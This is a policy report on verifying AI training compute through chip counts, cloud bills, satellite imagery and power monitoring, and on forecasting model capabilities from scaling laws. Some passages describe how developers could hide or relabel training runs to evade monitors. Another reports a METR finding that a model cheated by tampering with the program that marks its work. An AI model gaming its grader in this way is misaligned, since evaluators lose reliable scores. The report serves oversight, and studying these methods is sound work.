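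The chip's data sheet gives its peak speed, which depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, takes 10^15 operations a second as the peak of Nvidia's H100 chip with 16-bit numbers. With 8-bit numbers the peak is about twice as high, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* for estimating the size of data centres assumes that most frontier training runs use them. If the company in the example trained with 8-bit numbers and still achieved 40 per cent of the peak, it would use about 6.2 × 10^26 FLOP on the same chips in the same time. An estimate based on a form that records only the number of chips could therefore be wrong by a factor of two even if the company fills it in truthfully.

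The share of their peak speed that the chips achieve is the hardest quantity to check from outside the company. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, and how long they wait depends on the company's engineering. If the share is between 30 and 50 per cent, the run in the example uses between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists estimating the best achievable share for a given job and cluster as an open research problem.

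The example is close to a real case. OpenAI said it built GPT-6 Astra with its largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs (the usual type of AI chip) at its Stargate site in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The head of Nvidia, which sold the chips, also put the number at about 100,000. The chips were newer than the H100. If each had a peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and OpenAI achieved 40 per cent of that, the cluster would pass 10^26 FLOP in less than 12 days.

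The word "chip" needs a definition because a reported count may refer to single GPUs or to whole server racks. The headline of PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used to train OpenAI's latest* refers to GPUs, but the article's text describes them as server racks. Each of these racks holds 72 GPUs, so 100,000 racks would hold 7.2 million. Epoch AI has found that industry figures of this kind usually refer to single GPUs, but a regulator should ask which unit is meant rather than assume.

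### Sales records and cloud bills

Very few companies make advanced AI chips, so their sales records are a good starting point for counting the chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, a series of short analyses, estimates that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026, enough for eight clusters of 100,000. If chip makers told officials who bought their chips, a developer could not easily claim to own far fewer than it had bought.

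Sales records are less reliable once chips change hands. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. Such gaps would be a serious problem for an international treaty, but they matter less to a regulator checking whether a well-known American company has described its next training run correctly.

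Many developers rent their chips from cloud providers, which need detailed records to bill their customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists chip types, chip-hours, network layout, power draw and network traffic among the information providers already collect. Chip-hours are especially useful because they combine the number of chips with the time. The run in the example, which uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, should appear as 216 million chip-hours. If the provider billed the company for 400 million over the same period, an official would have good reason to ask what the other 184 million were for, though the company might just have used them to serve its own customers.

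When a company owns its data centres, regulators have no cloud bills to check its plans against. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that auditors receive detailed but anonymized usage reports from the largest data centres, whoever owns them. Inspectors could later visit and check that the chips match the reports. A law would have to require these reports, whereas cloud bills already exist.

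### What power and satellite images reveal

Officials can also estimate the number of chips from the power a site needs. Suppose a site has 100,000 chips that each draw 1,200 watts. Epoch AI multiplies the chips' power by about 1.74 to allow for the rest of the servers and other computing equipment, which gives about 209 megawatts. Cooling and other losses can add another 40 per cent at peak, which brings the site to about 290 megawatts. Epoch AI puts each building at the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, at 147 megawatts, so this cluster would need about as much power as two of them.

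Epoch AI estimates a data centre's power without the company's help by combining satellite images with permits, company statements and news reports. Data centres resemble warehouses but have rows of cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation. Its researchers identify the type of cooling unit, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat they can remove using a formula fitted to hundreds of commercial products. At a Google site in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit stated.

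The method is usually less accurate than that. The formula's results were between 77 and 118 per cent of the other estimates Epoch AI had for comparison. This range somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy because Epoch AI had adjusted the formula using the same comparisons. A further analysis suggests that an estimate of a site's computing power is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 per cent of the time. An estimate of 209 megawatts would then correspond to between about 71,000 and 140,000 chips of the type in the example. This would cast doubt on a company's claim to have 30,000 chips, but not on a claim to have 80,000.

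If the official also allows for the chips running at 30 to 50 per cent of their peak speed, the estimate for a 90-day run on the whole site ranges from about 1.7 to 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP. That range is much too wide to enforce the European Commission's standard that a company's own estimate should be accurate to within 30 per cent. But the whole range is above 10^26 FLOP, so the official can be fairly confident that the run would cross that threshold.

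Large mistakes are still possible. Epoch AI mistook one kind of cooling unit for another at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and first estimated the site at 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside, so the formula doesn't work for them. Epoch AI thinks its database covers about 45 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 78 per cent. An official who wanted to repeat the work would also need trained analysts, since Epoch AI does not explain in detail how to read the images, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out.

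Images and permits can be available much earlier than a filing, because building a data centre takes far longer than planning a single training run. Epoch AI can often see two or three years ahead. However, a company may build less than its permits cover, or build it later. Microsoft, for example, paused the second phase of the Wisconsin site in January 2025. Requests for grid power are worse evidence, because developers often ask for more than they will use.

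### Evidence from the chips themselves

After a training run, the best evidence of how much compute it used is inside the data centre. Without that evidence, outsiders can make only very rough estimates, even for well-known models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o took between 1 and 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, it gave a speculative range of 0.5 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so it could not tell whether the model had crossed the 10^26 threshold, which Anthropic could have checked in its own logs.

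Shavit designed a system that would let an inspector check such logs without trusting the company. Software built into each chip would save a copy of part of the model at random moments, along with a short digital fingerprint of it. The company would keep a transcript of the run, including its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The inspector could then repeat some of the training to test whether the transcript leads to the fingerprinted copy. A genuine transcript would show most of the facts that a company might have misreported in advance: the total compute, the contents of the training data and how much of the run was reinforcement learning.

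The company might try to hide the chips it used, so the inspector would also examine a random sample of all the chips it owns. Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 chips, about 60 inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a run of 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, which used about 400 times less compute, would take more than 24,000 inspections a year, because a smaller run leaves evidence on fewer chips. The system is therefore practical only for frontier models, which are roughly the ones a regulator would want to check.

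Nobody has built the whole system. The chips would need security features that many older ones lack, chip makers would have to cooperate, and somebody would have to track every large chip purchase. Shavit also found no simple way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt.

Later work breaks the problem into smaller parts. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would first rule out chips that could not support a large training run and then check how the owners use the rest. Baker and colleagues separate the task of confirming that a company has described its declared work truthfully from that of making sure it is not doing any undeclared work. A national regulator could learn a lot from the first task alone. Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent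 kinds of evidence, from security features in chips to interviews with staff. They think the technical methods could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, but whistleblower programmes and interviews could start with little preparation.

Several experiments in 2026 tested one of these methods, which is to measure electricity. For *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) attached a current probe to a single Nvidia H200 chip and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Using the recordings, they distinguished between training, ordinary use of a finished model, and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy.

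A regulator is more likely to have a meter on the whole building than on each chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) look for a rhythm in the building's power use, which rises and falls about once a second during training as the chips finish a burst of calculation and exchange their results. Their detector found at least 96 per cent of training runs that nobody had tried to hide, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. An operator could sometimes conceal training, but this usually took considerable extra compute. All the data came from a simulation, however, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

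*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes the reverse approach, in which the inspector records what the declared work looks like and flags anything different, so nobody has to guess in advance how a company might cheat. In tests on one chip with small models, this method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second periods that contained hidden training. But it depends on an honest recording. When training was mixed into the recording of permitted work, the monitor could miss hidden training, and the inspector would have no obvious sign that something was wrong.

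These meters can detect training, but they don't measure how many operations a company has used. A regulator checking a filing would mainly use them to confirm the start and end dates. Those dates and a chip count would establish two of the four quantities in the formula, but the share of the peak would have to come from logs.

### Capacity and intent

A company whose cluster could deliver 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days may not be planning a training run that large. Most of the computing in AI research goes to work other than models' final training runs. According to Epoch AI, media reports indicate that OpenAI used most of its compute in 2024 for experiments. A March 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also concluded, using evidence from the stock market listings of the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, that final runs account for a minority of spending on research compute.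 A company with 100,000 chips might therefore use only 30,000 of them for its next big model, and regulators couldn't tell this from satellite images.

Outsiders may not know who is using a cluster. Developers rent space from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, often under secret agreements. Several customers may also share a site, in which case the building's power data would combine their usage.

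A company can also spread one run over several sites, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Its chief system architect, quoted in *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on the model, said the run needed more compute than any one cluster could supply. An inspector who visited only one of the sites could have greatly underestimated the size of the run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that software for recognizing training becomes less accurate when a company divides the work among cloud providers. The remedy is to require the company to report the run's total compute and name every site, so that leaving one out would be a false statement.

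Relabelling is harder to deal with, because the measurements can all be accurate. A company might call the first month of a run an experiment, then continue from there if the results are good. The bill would show the same number of chip-hours either way. An official would need to know which model the work produced, and the company's records are much more useful for this than its electricity meter.

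### What counts as training

Even an honest company with perfect logs may not know what total to report. When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, about 99 per cent of a model's training compute went into pre-training, in which it learns to predict text. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, note that observers by then put the share of later stages, such as reinforcement learning, at 10 to 20 per cent. They list several other kinds of computing that might or might not count:

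- generating synthetic data, which an existing model writes for the new one to learn from
- repeating work after a run crashes and restarts from an earlier point
- trying a training technique that turns out not to help
- running a model that keeps learning after its release

Suppose a company uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training, 1 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 3 × 10^25 to generate synthetic data and 2 × 10^25 to repeat work after crashes. The total is 9 × 10^25 if only the first two count, 1.2 × 10^26 if synthetic data is included, and 1.4 × 10^26 if all four count. Whether the model crosses the 10^26 threshold therefore depends on which computation the rule counts. The European Commission's guidelines settle some of these questions for the EU, but a company that files in several places may have to calculate a different total for each.

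A training total also doesn't show how much computing the finished model will do when people use it, which is called inference. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have trained models to reason at length before they answer, and the same model usually does better on difficult tasks if it has more time to reason. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models in coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold.

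### How much compute says about capability

Until 2025, each new generation of OpenAI's GPT models used around 100 times as much training compute as the last. But Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that GPT-5 took less compute than its immediate predecessor, although it was better at many useful tasks such as coding and search. An official who had compared the two models' planned compute in advance would probably have expected GPT-5 to be weaker.

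The explanation is new reinforcement learning methods, which Epoch AI estimates could reduce the pre-training needed for a given level of performance by roughly ten times. For example, a developer that had spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same result by cutting pre-training to $20 million and keeping later training at $2 million. Epoch AI warns that the tenfold estimate is rough, is based on limited data and varies between benchmarks. OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks the company lacked the time, data and experience to do so while its competitors were catching up.

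GPT-4.5 is a reason not to read too much into compute. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You said he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. This is an outsider's guess, but it fits OpenAI's change of course.

In the same 2025 article, however, Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5, because developers would soon run out of easy gains from reinforcement learning and return to larger runs. OpenAI's description of GPT-6 Astra as its largest run ever supports this prediction. Astra ranked first on Epoch AI's general index of capabilities in September 2026, with 166 points against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. In software engineering, Epoch AI scored Astra at 164 and Fable at 167. More compute seems to have helped OpenAI, but an official could not have predicted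 from the run's size alone which company would lead in which field.

Efficiency gains make comparisons over time even harder. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. Their 95 per cent confidence interval of five to 14 months is equivalent to an efficiency gain of between 1.8 and 5.3 times a year. Amodei's team estimated a gain of roughly 1.7 times a year in 2020, and in January 2025 he guessed that the rate was about four times a year.

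Suppose two companies each use 3 × 10^26 FLOP for a training run, one now and one in two years. At the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, the later run would match one using about 10^27 FLOP with today's methods, and at the high end about 8 × 10^27. Their estimate is based on how well models released before the new reasoning methods predict text, so it leaves out the kind of sudden efficiency gain that made GPT-5 possible.

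### Deciding whom to ask

Compute can help a regulator even if it predicts capability badly. Belfield accepts that basing rules on capabilities and risks would be more direct, but values a compute threshold as an early sign of which few companies deserve a closer look. The regulator can then examine the expected capabilities of those companies' models. On this view, a mistake in the threshold would lead the regulator to question some companies needlessly or miss one, but not to misjudge whether a model is dangerous.

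The threshold has to rise over time to keep covering only a few companies. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, counted two publicly available models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025 and forecast between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028. Their median forecast is that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year. But a company would need to know the size of its competitors' largest run to tell whether that rule applied to it. A regulator that received every company's figures could publish the current threshold without naming the company whose run set it.

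Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather select companies than models, for example by their annual spending on AI research or computing. A developer above the limit would have to answer questions about all its relevant work, including small models like o1-mini. This avoids most arguments about what counts as training and gives companies less reason to divide or relabel a run. It would miss a newcomer that found a much cheaper way to build a powerful model, and accountants can also argue about what counts as research spending. But a company's spending changes more slowly than its training methods, and auditors already have experience checking it. The regulator could then use the planned compute of each run to help decide which projects to ask about first.

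## Predicting a model's abilities before it is trained

A developer can forecast a new model's abilities better by training smaller models with the same methods and extrapolating from their results than by using the new model's planned compute alone. Such extrapolations can be very accurate for a model's general prediction error and fairly accurate for some benchmarks. But researchers have mostly tested them on exam-style questions and short coding problems, which are very different from the dangerous abilities that officials worry about.

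### The GPT-4 forecast

The best-known example is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after the training run started, OpenAI predicted the finished model's loss, or prediction error, on a large body of the company's own code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI fitted a scaling law to smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the loss and C is the training compute. The constant c is the loss that would remain however much compute OpenAI used, because nobody can predict every line of code perfectly. The rest of the loss, aC^b, shrinks as compute grows because the exponent b is negative, and a sets its size.

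Suppose that GPT-4's compute counts as 1, as it does in OpenAI's charts, and that the fit gives a = 0.2, b = −0.1 and c = 1. A model with a ten-thousandth of that compute would have a loss of 0.2 × 10^0.4 + 1, or about 1.5, and GPT-4 would have a loss of 1.2. Each tenfold increase in compute would reduce the loss above c by about a fifth.

The smaller models in the real fit used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and OpenAI used no partial results from the main run. OpenAI reports that the fit predicted the final loss "with high accuracy" but gives no figure for the error.

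OpenAI also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short computer programs. It used HumanEval, a set of 164 coding problems, left out the 15 hardest and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. It then extrapolated from models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, using the formula

−(average of log pass rate) = αC^−k

where the pass rate is the share of attempts that solve a problem, and α and k are positive constants. OpenAI published a chart for the third-easiest group only, where the forecast was very accurate. It says the forecasts for the other five groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

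OpenAI forecast an average log pass rate, which does not determine the average pass rate. A model that solves one problem in 90 per cent of its attempts and another in 10 per cent has the same average log pass rate as a model that solves both in 30 per cent. But the first model's average pass rate is 50 per cent and the second's is 30 per cent. An accurate forecast could therefore still leave an official unsure how many programs the model would get right.

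Leaving out the hardest problems matters more. The method works only if every smaller model solves each problem at least once in many attempts, since otherwise there is no pass rate to extrapolate. This restriction is reasonable for a coding test but a serious problem for a regulator, because smaller models may entirely lack the abilities the regulator most wants to know about.

Extrapolating from earlier models would have given the wrong prediction on another task, Hindsight Neglect, in which a model judges whether a bet was worth taking. If a woman has a 90 per cent chance of losing $100 and a 10 per cent chance of winning $5, the bet is bad even if she wins, so the right answer is no. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees several examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, so it may learn to judge bets by their outcome. Larger models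 had done worse than smaller ones until GPT-4 reversed the trend. OpenAI presents the reversal as evidence that some capabilities remain hard to predict.

Outsiders can't verify much of this. OpenAI says it registered its coding forecasts before training finished, but it doesn't name anyone outside the company who received them. It also withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, so outsiders couldn't redo the fit. A regulator that had received the forecasts and the smaller models' scores at the time could have confirmed when the forecasts were made and checked the fit. OpenAI said it planned to register forecasts of various capabilities before future large training runs, and hoped this would become a common goal in the field.

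### Why a good loss forecast can miss a test score

A test score can jump while the loss falls smoothly. Suppose a model has to get all ten steps of a task right. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it completes the task about 11 per cent of the time. At 90 per cent per step it completes the task 35 per cent of the time, and at 95 per cent it does so 60 per cent of the time. A forecast that is five points too low for each step could therefore be 25 points too low for the whole task.

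Multiple-choice tests have no such steps, but they are hard to predict too. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely the models' scores correlated with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90 per cent of questions when the score was the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer out of everything it could write next. That share fell to 40 per cent when they compared the correct answer only with the other listed answers, as a multiple-choice test does, and it fell further when they marked each answer right or wrong.

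Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast because they depend on the probabilities a model gives to the wrong answers as well as the right one. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 3 per cent and the most tempting wrong answer 2 per cent, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives them 6 and 8 per cent, so it gets the question wrong even though it is better at predicting the right answer. To forecast the score, a developer would also have to forecast how the probabilities of the wrong answers change with scale. Schaeffer and colleagues think this might be possible, but the largest models they tested had 13 billion parameters, so we can't infer from their results how predictable a frontier model's scores are.

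### Which tests follow a trend

Scores on some tests are much more predictable than on others. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that models' scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 (39 per cent). On the other 28, scores jumped suddenly, got worse, changed direction, were too noisy, or showed no trend.

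Small differences in how researchers set up a test also mattered. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, one group's scores rose and fell as scale increased, while another group's followed a clear trend. One difference was that the first group gave its models fewer answer choices. Because results can depend on these details, a developer has some room to choose a version of a test that makes its forecasts look good, or to blame the set-up when a forecast fails.

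The 39 per cent figure comes from one set of models and counts only tasks that fit a simple formula, so it does not measure how often forecasts inside frontier companies succeed. Lourie, Hu and Cho also accept that better methods may overcome some of the difficulties.

Later work at Apple is more encouraging. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 experiments with models of up to 17 billion parameters. They fitted a formula that goes straight from compute to the test score:

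−log Q = A / C^α

Q is the share of questions a model gets right, adjusted for guessing on multiple-choice tests, and A and α are constants fitted separately for each benchmark. The researchers used training runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOP to predict the scores of models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error across twelve benchmarks was about two percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on school mathematics problems.

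Krajewski and colleagues also tried the more common approach of predicting the loss from compute and then the score from the loss. This two-step method had an average error of more than four points, compared with 1.5 for the direct formula, although its curves often fitted the smaller models better. Errors in the predicted loss grew when it was used to predict the score. Officials should therefore not give too much weight to how closely a curve fits the scores of a company's existing models.

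The formula predicts 59 per cent for the next model in the filing described earlier, in which the company's last two models scored 30 and 45 per cent and each run used ten times as much compute as the one before. The company's own forecast was almost the same, at 60. But a fit to only two models is sensitive to small errors in their scores. If the second model's true score was 43 per cent, the prediction falls to 55, and if it was 47, the prediction rises to 62.

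Krajewski and colleagues did not test an increase in compute as large as tenfold. They used the same architecture and training methods throughout, and left out post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a finished product. Models they trained only on general web text did no better than chance at coding and mathematics, so a forecast has to state what the training data will be. An official would need calibrated ranges to judge how far to trust a single forecast, but the paper reports average errors instead.

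Some forecasts may have failed because of flaws in the small experiments they were based on. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, studied tuning, the search for good settings such as how fast a model adjusts during training. When they tried four combinations of settings at each model size, they found no scaling law, and with 16 they could not estimate one reliably. With 64 the law was clear but imprecise, and it was accurate only with 256. Small models were much more sensitive to their settings than larger ones.

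This suggests that officials could learn something useful simply by asking how many settings the company tried. If a company tuned its small models badly, progress with scale may look faster than it is. However, the largest model in the study had only 268 million parameters, and the researchers were predicting loss, not test scores. They also warn that, even after careful tuning, small errors compound when the loss is extrapolated to much larger models.

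### What happens after pre-training

In 2023, forecasters could largely ignore post-training for some purposes. OpenAI found that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after training on human feedback. By 2025, ignoring post-training was no longer safe, because a curve fitted only to pre-training would have left out GPT-5's gains from reinforcement learning.

One response is to forecast what good post-training could achieve with a model of a given size. Zhang, Jin and colleagues did this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), using scores from about 7,000 models. For each amount of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98 per cent of models should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, for example, that score was 54 per cent on a set of hard mathematics problems and 83 per cent on a test of following instructions.

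Among models released in the next three months, the share below the boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98% on four of six benchmarks. The mathematics boundary kept moving up as methods improved. This is awkward for officials, because finding flaws in software is probably more like doing hard mathematics than recalling facts.

On average, the boundaries based on compute missed the intended share by 2.2 points and those that ignored compute missed it by 3.6, a smaller difference than one might expect. Zhang and colleagues tested their boundaries only within the range of compute they had already seen, so the results don't show how well the method would work for the largest training run yet. Officials could still use it to ask why a company expects a much lower score than others have reached with similar compute.

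A developer can also improve its forecast after training begins. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) tracked indirect measures of ability in early versions of a model and extrapolated them to about four times the compute in pre-training. In a 90-day run at a steady pace, a developer could therefore forecast the final result after about 23 days, which would give officials two months' notice. In post-training, the paper extrapolated to only about twice the compute. The measures also follow test scores imperfectly, so a good extrapolation of a measure could still give a poor forecast of the score.

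### Trends across many benchmarks

Combining many benchmarks reduces the effect of any one test's peculiarities. Epoch AI does this in its general index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method is in Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They place models and benchmarks on the same scale and assume that

score = σ(s × (M − D))

where M is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 that gives a score of 50 per cent when M equals D. They estimated all these values from 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

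Ho and colleagues then used the combined measure to predict a model's time horizon, as measured by the research organization METR. The time horizon is the length of task that a model completes successfully half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. They fitted the relationship on about 60 per cent of the models and tested it on the rest. The combined measure explained 85 per cent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62 per cent. FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, reached 97 per cent, but with only about ten models to compare. Predictions from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, were less accurate than guessing the average.

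An aggregate score therefore seems better for forecasting general ability, but it is worse for forecasting a particular ability. Ho and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability suggested and worse on a test involving images, while Google's Gemini models did better on the image test. An official who had forecast Claude Mythos Preview's place on a general index would not have known to prepare for it to find thousands of software flaws.

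Forecasters can also extrapolate the aggregate over time, without any information about a company's plans. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Ho and colleagues estimated that, if this continued, the best model in October 2028 would have a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. The interval is so wide because adding only 0.1 units multiplies the time horizon by about 1.45.

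Ho and colleagues call this a naive forecast because it takes no account of what drives the trend, but it is still useful for judging a developer's forecast. Epoch AI publishes curves that convert an index value into an expected score on each benchmark, so officials could work out what the public trend implies before they read a filing. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 3 and a steepness of 2, a model with a capability of 2.65, about that of GPT-5, should score 33 per cent, and a model a year further along the trend should score 60 per cent. Officials would learn little from a company's forecast of 62 per cent, but they would have good reason to ask the company to explain a forecast of 85 per cent.

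### When one model has several scores

A forecast is of little use if people can disagree afterwards about what the score was. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated attempts in which the model had cheated. A model cheats if, for example, it tampers with the program that marks its work. Counting such attempts as successes gives a higher estimate than counting them as failures.

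The highest of these estimates is about 24 times the lowest. On Ho and colleagues' trend, the time horizon doubles roughly every four months, so the treatment of cheating can change the estimate by as much as about a year and a half of progress would. If OpenAI had forecast 50 hours before training, it would have been more than four times too high, slightly too low or more than five times too low, depending on which estimate the forecast was compared with.

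The software around a model can matter as much. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether models can work out unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, gave GPT-6 Astra two scores on the same day in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. A forecast of 80 per cent would have been about 17 points too high for the first harness and about 20 points too low for the second.

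Both scores are valid. The score from the standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies, while the other score better indicates what a well-equipped user could do with the model. An official worried about misuse should probably give the second score more weight, because attackers can build their own software too.

Benchmarks can also contain mistakes. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the first version of FrontierMath's hardest tier at 40 per cent, and rescales scores so that the highest possible score counts as 100 per cent. A raw score of 45 per cent then becomes 75 per cent, so a forecast of 45 per cent would be exactly right for the raw score but 30 points too low for the rescaled one. Epoch AI also takes each model's highest score across settings such as thinking time, whereas a developer might have forecast the score at the ordinary setting.

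Test problems can also leak into the training data. OpenAI found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, had accidentally entered GPT-4's training data, and excluded the collection from its results. If OpenAI had filed a forecast for BIG-bench with a regulator, the company and the regulator would have needed to agree on how to treat a score that might partly reflect memorized answers.

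### What a scoreable forecast must fix in advance

No US or EU rule yet requires a capability forecast that settles all these points. To make one scoreable, the developer and the regulator would have to agree on the following before training:

- **The model.** What training compute and data does the forecast assume, and does it concern the model before or after post-training?
- **The test.** Which version will they use, and what happens to faulty or leaked problems?
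- **The conditions.** Which harness and tools may the model use, how many attempts does it get, how long may it think, and are its safeguards switched off?
- **The marking.** Who runs the test and when, and how do cheating and refusals to answer count?
- **The prediction.** What range does the developer expect, and with what probability?

The company should also file the scores and compute of the smaller models used to make the forecast, so that officials can redo the fit and see how far the forecast extrapolates beyond the data.

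A forecast might read: "If we use between 2.5 and 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, there is an 80 per cent chance that the finished model will solve between 52 and 68 per cent of the problems in version 2 of the test." Under the agreed terms, if the company halved the compute for the run, the forecast would lapse and the company would have to file a new one. If the model scored 75 per cent after a run of the planned size, the forecast would count as a miss, though a single miss would prove little.

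If the test is fixed in advance, a company that knows the problems can train on them. To prevent this, the regulator could keep a large pool of problems secret, test the company's smaller models on some of them, and draw 400 others at random for the final test. A model that can solve 60 per cent of the pool would then usually score between 55 and 65 per cent, so the company shouldn't claim to predict the score more precisely than that.

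If the harness is agreed before training and better software appears during a long training run, the test result would understate what the model can do. The regulator could run the test twice, once with the agreed harness to score the forecast and once with the best software available to decide how worried to be.

Abilities that smaller models lack entirely are the hardest to forecast. If every existing model fails to build a working cyberattack from start to finish, the company has no trend in results to extrapolate. It could instead forecast the parts, such as finding a flaw, writing code to exploit it and avoiding detection. This would be informative, but small errors in the parts could add up to a large error for the whole attack. *Certified Safe* would require capability estimates at checkpoints during training, which could reveal such an error before the run ends.

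## Two dated predictions by Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have each volunteered dated predictions about AI, none with an agreed test or a probability. In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House that "powerful AI" could arrive as soon as late 2026. That October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of having an automated research intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The earlier dates have now arrived, so the predictions give some idea of what officials would receive if a law only asked companies when they expected their next big advance.

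### What Anthropic told the White House

On March 6, Anthropic (2025) sent a submission to the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the White House science office, which had asked for ideas for a national AI plan. The submission states that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a news post about the submission, Anthropic said more firmly that it expected them in late 2026 or early 2027. The submission also states that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

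The submission's phrase "could emerge as soon as" gives only an earliest date, so it would not be wrong even if no such system had appeared by 2035. The version in the news post would be wrong if no such system existed by about the middle of 2027. Transformer's *What AI companies want from Trump* quoted the news post's version, so the newsletter's readers may have got a bolder forecast than the officials who read the submission.

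Anthropic's definition of powerful AI has four clauses, and a system has to satisfy all of them.

The first requires intellectual abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. The evidence is strongest in mathematics. OpenAI has reported an AI-generated proof that resolves the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, counts formal mathematics as a field where AI is becoming superhuman, because computers can check the answers. But he adds that the best models struggle to learn from experience and fail at some tasks that people find easy. AI seems weaker at AI research. According to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development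 Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR investigated inside Anthropic and concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. It therefore seems premature to say that AI meets this standard in most disciplines.

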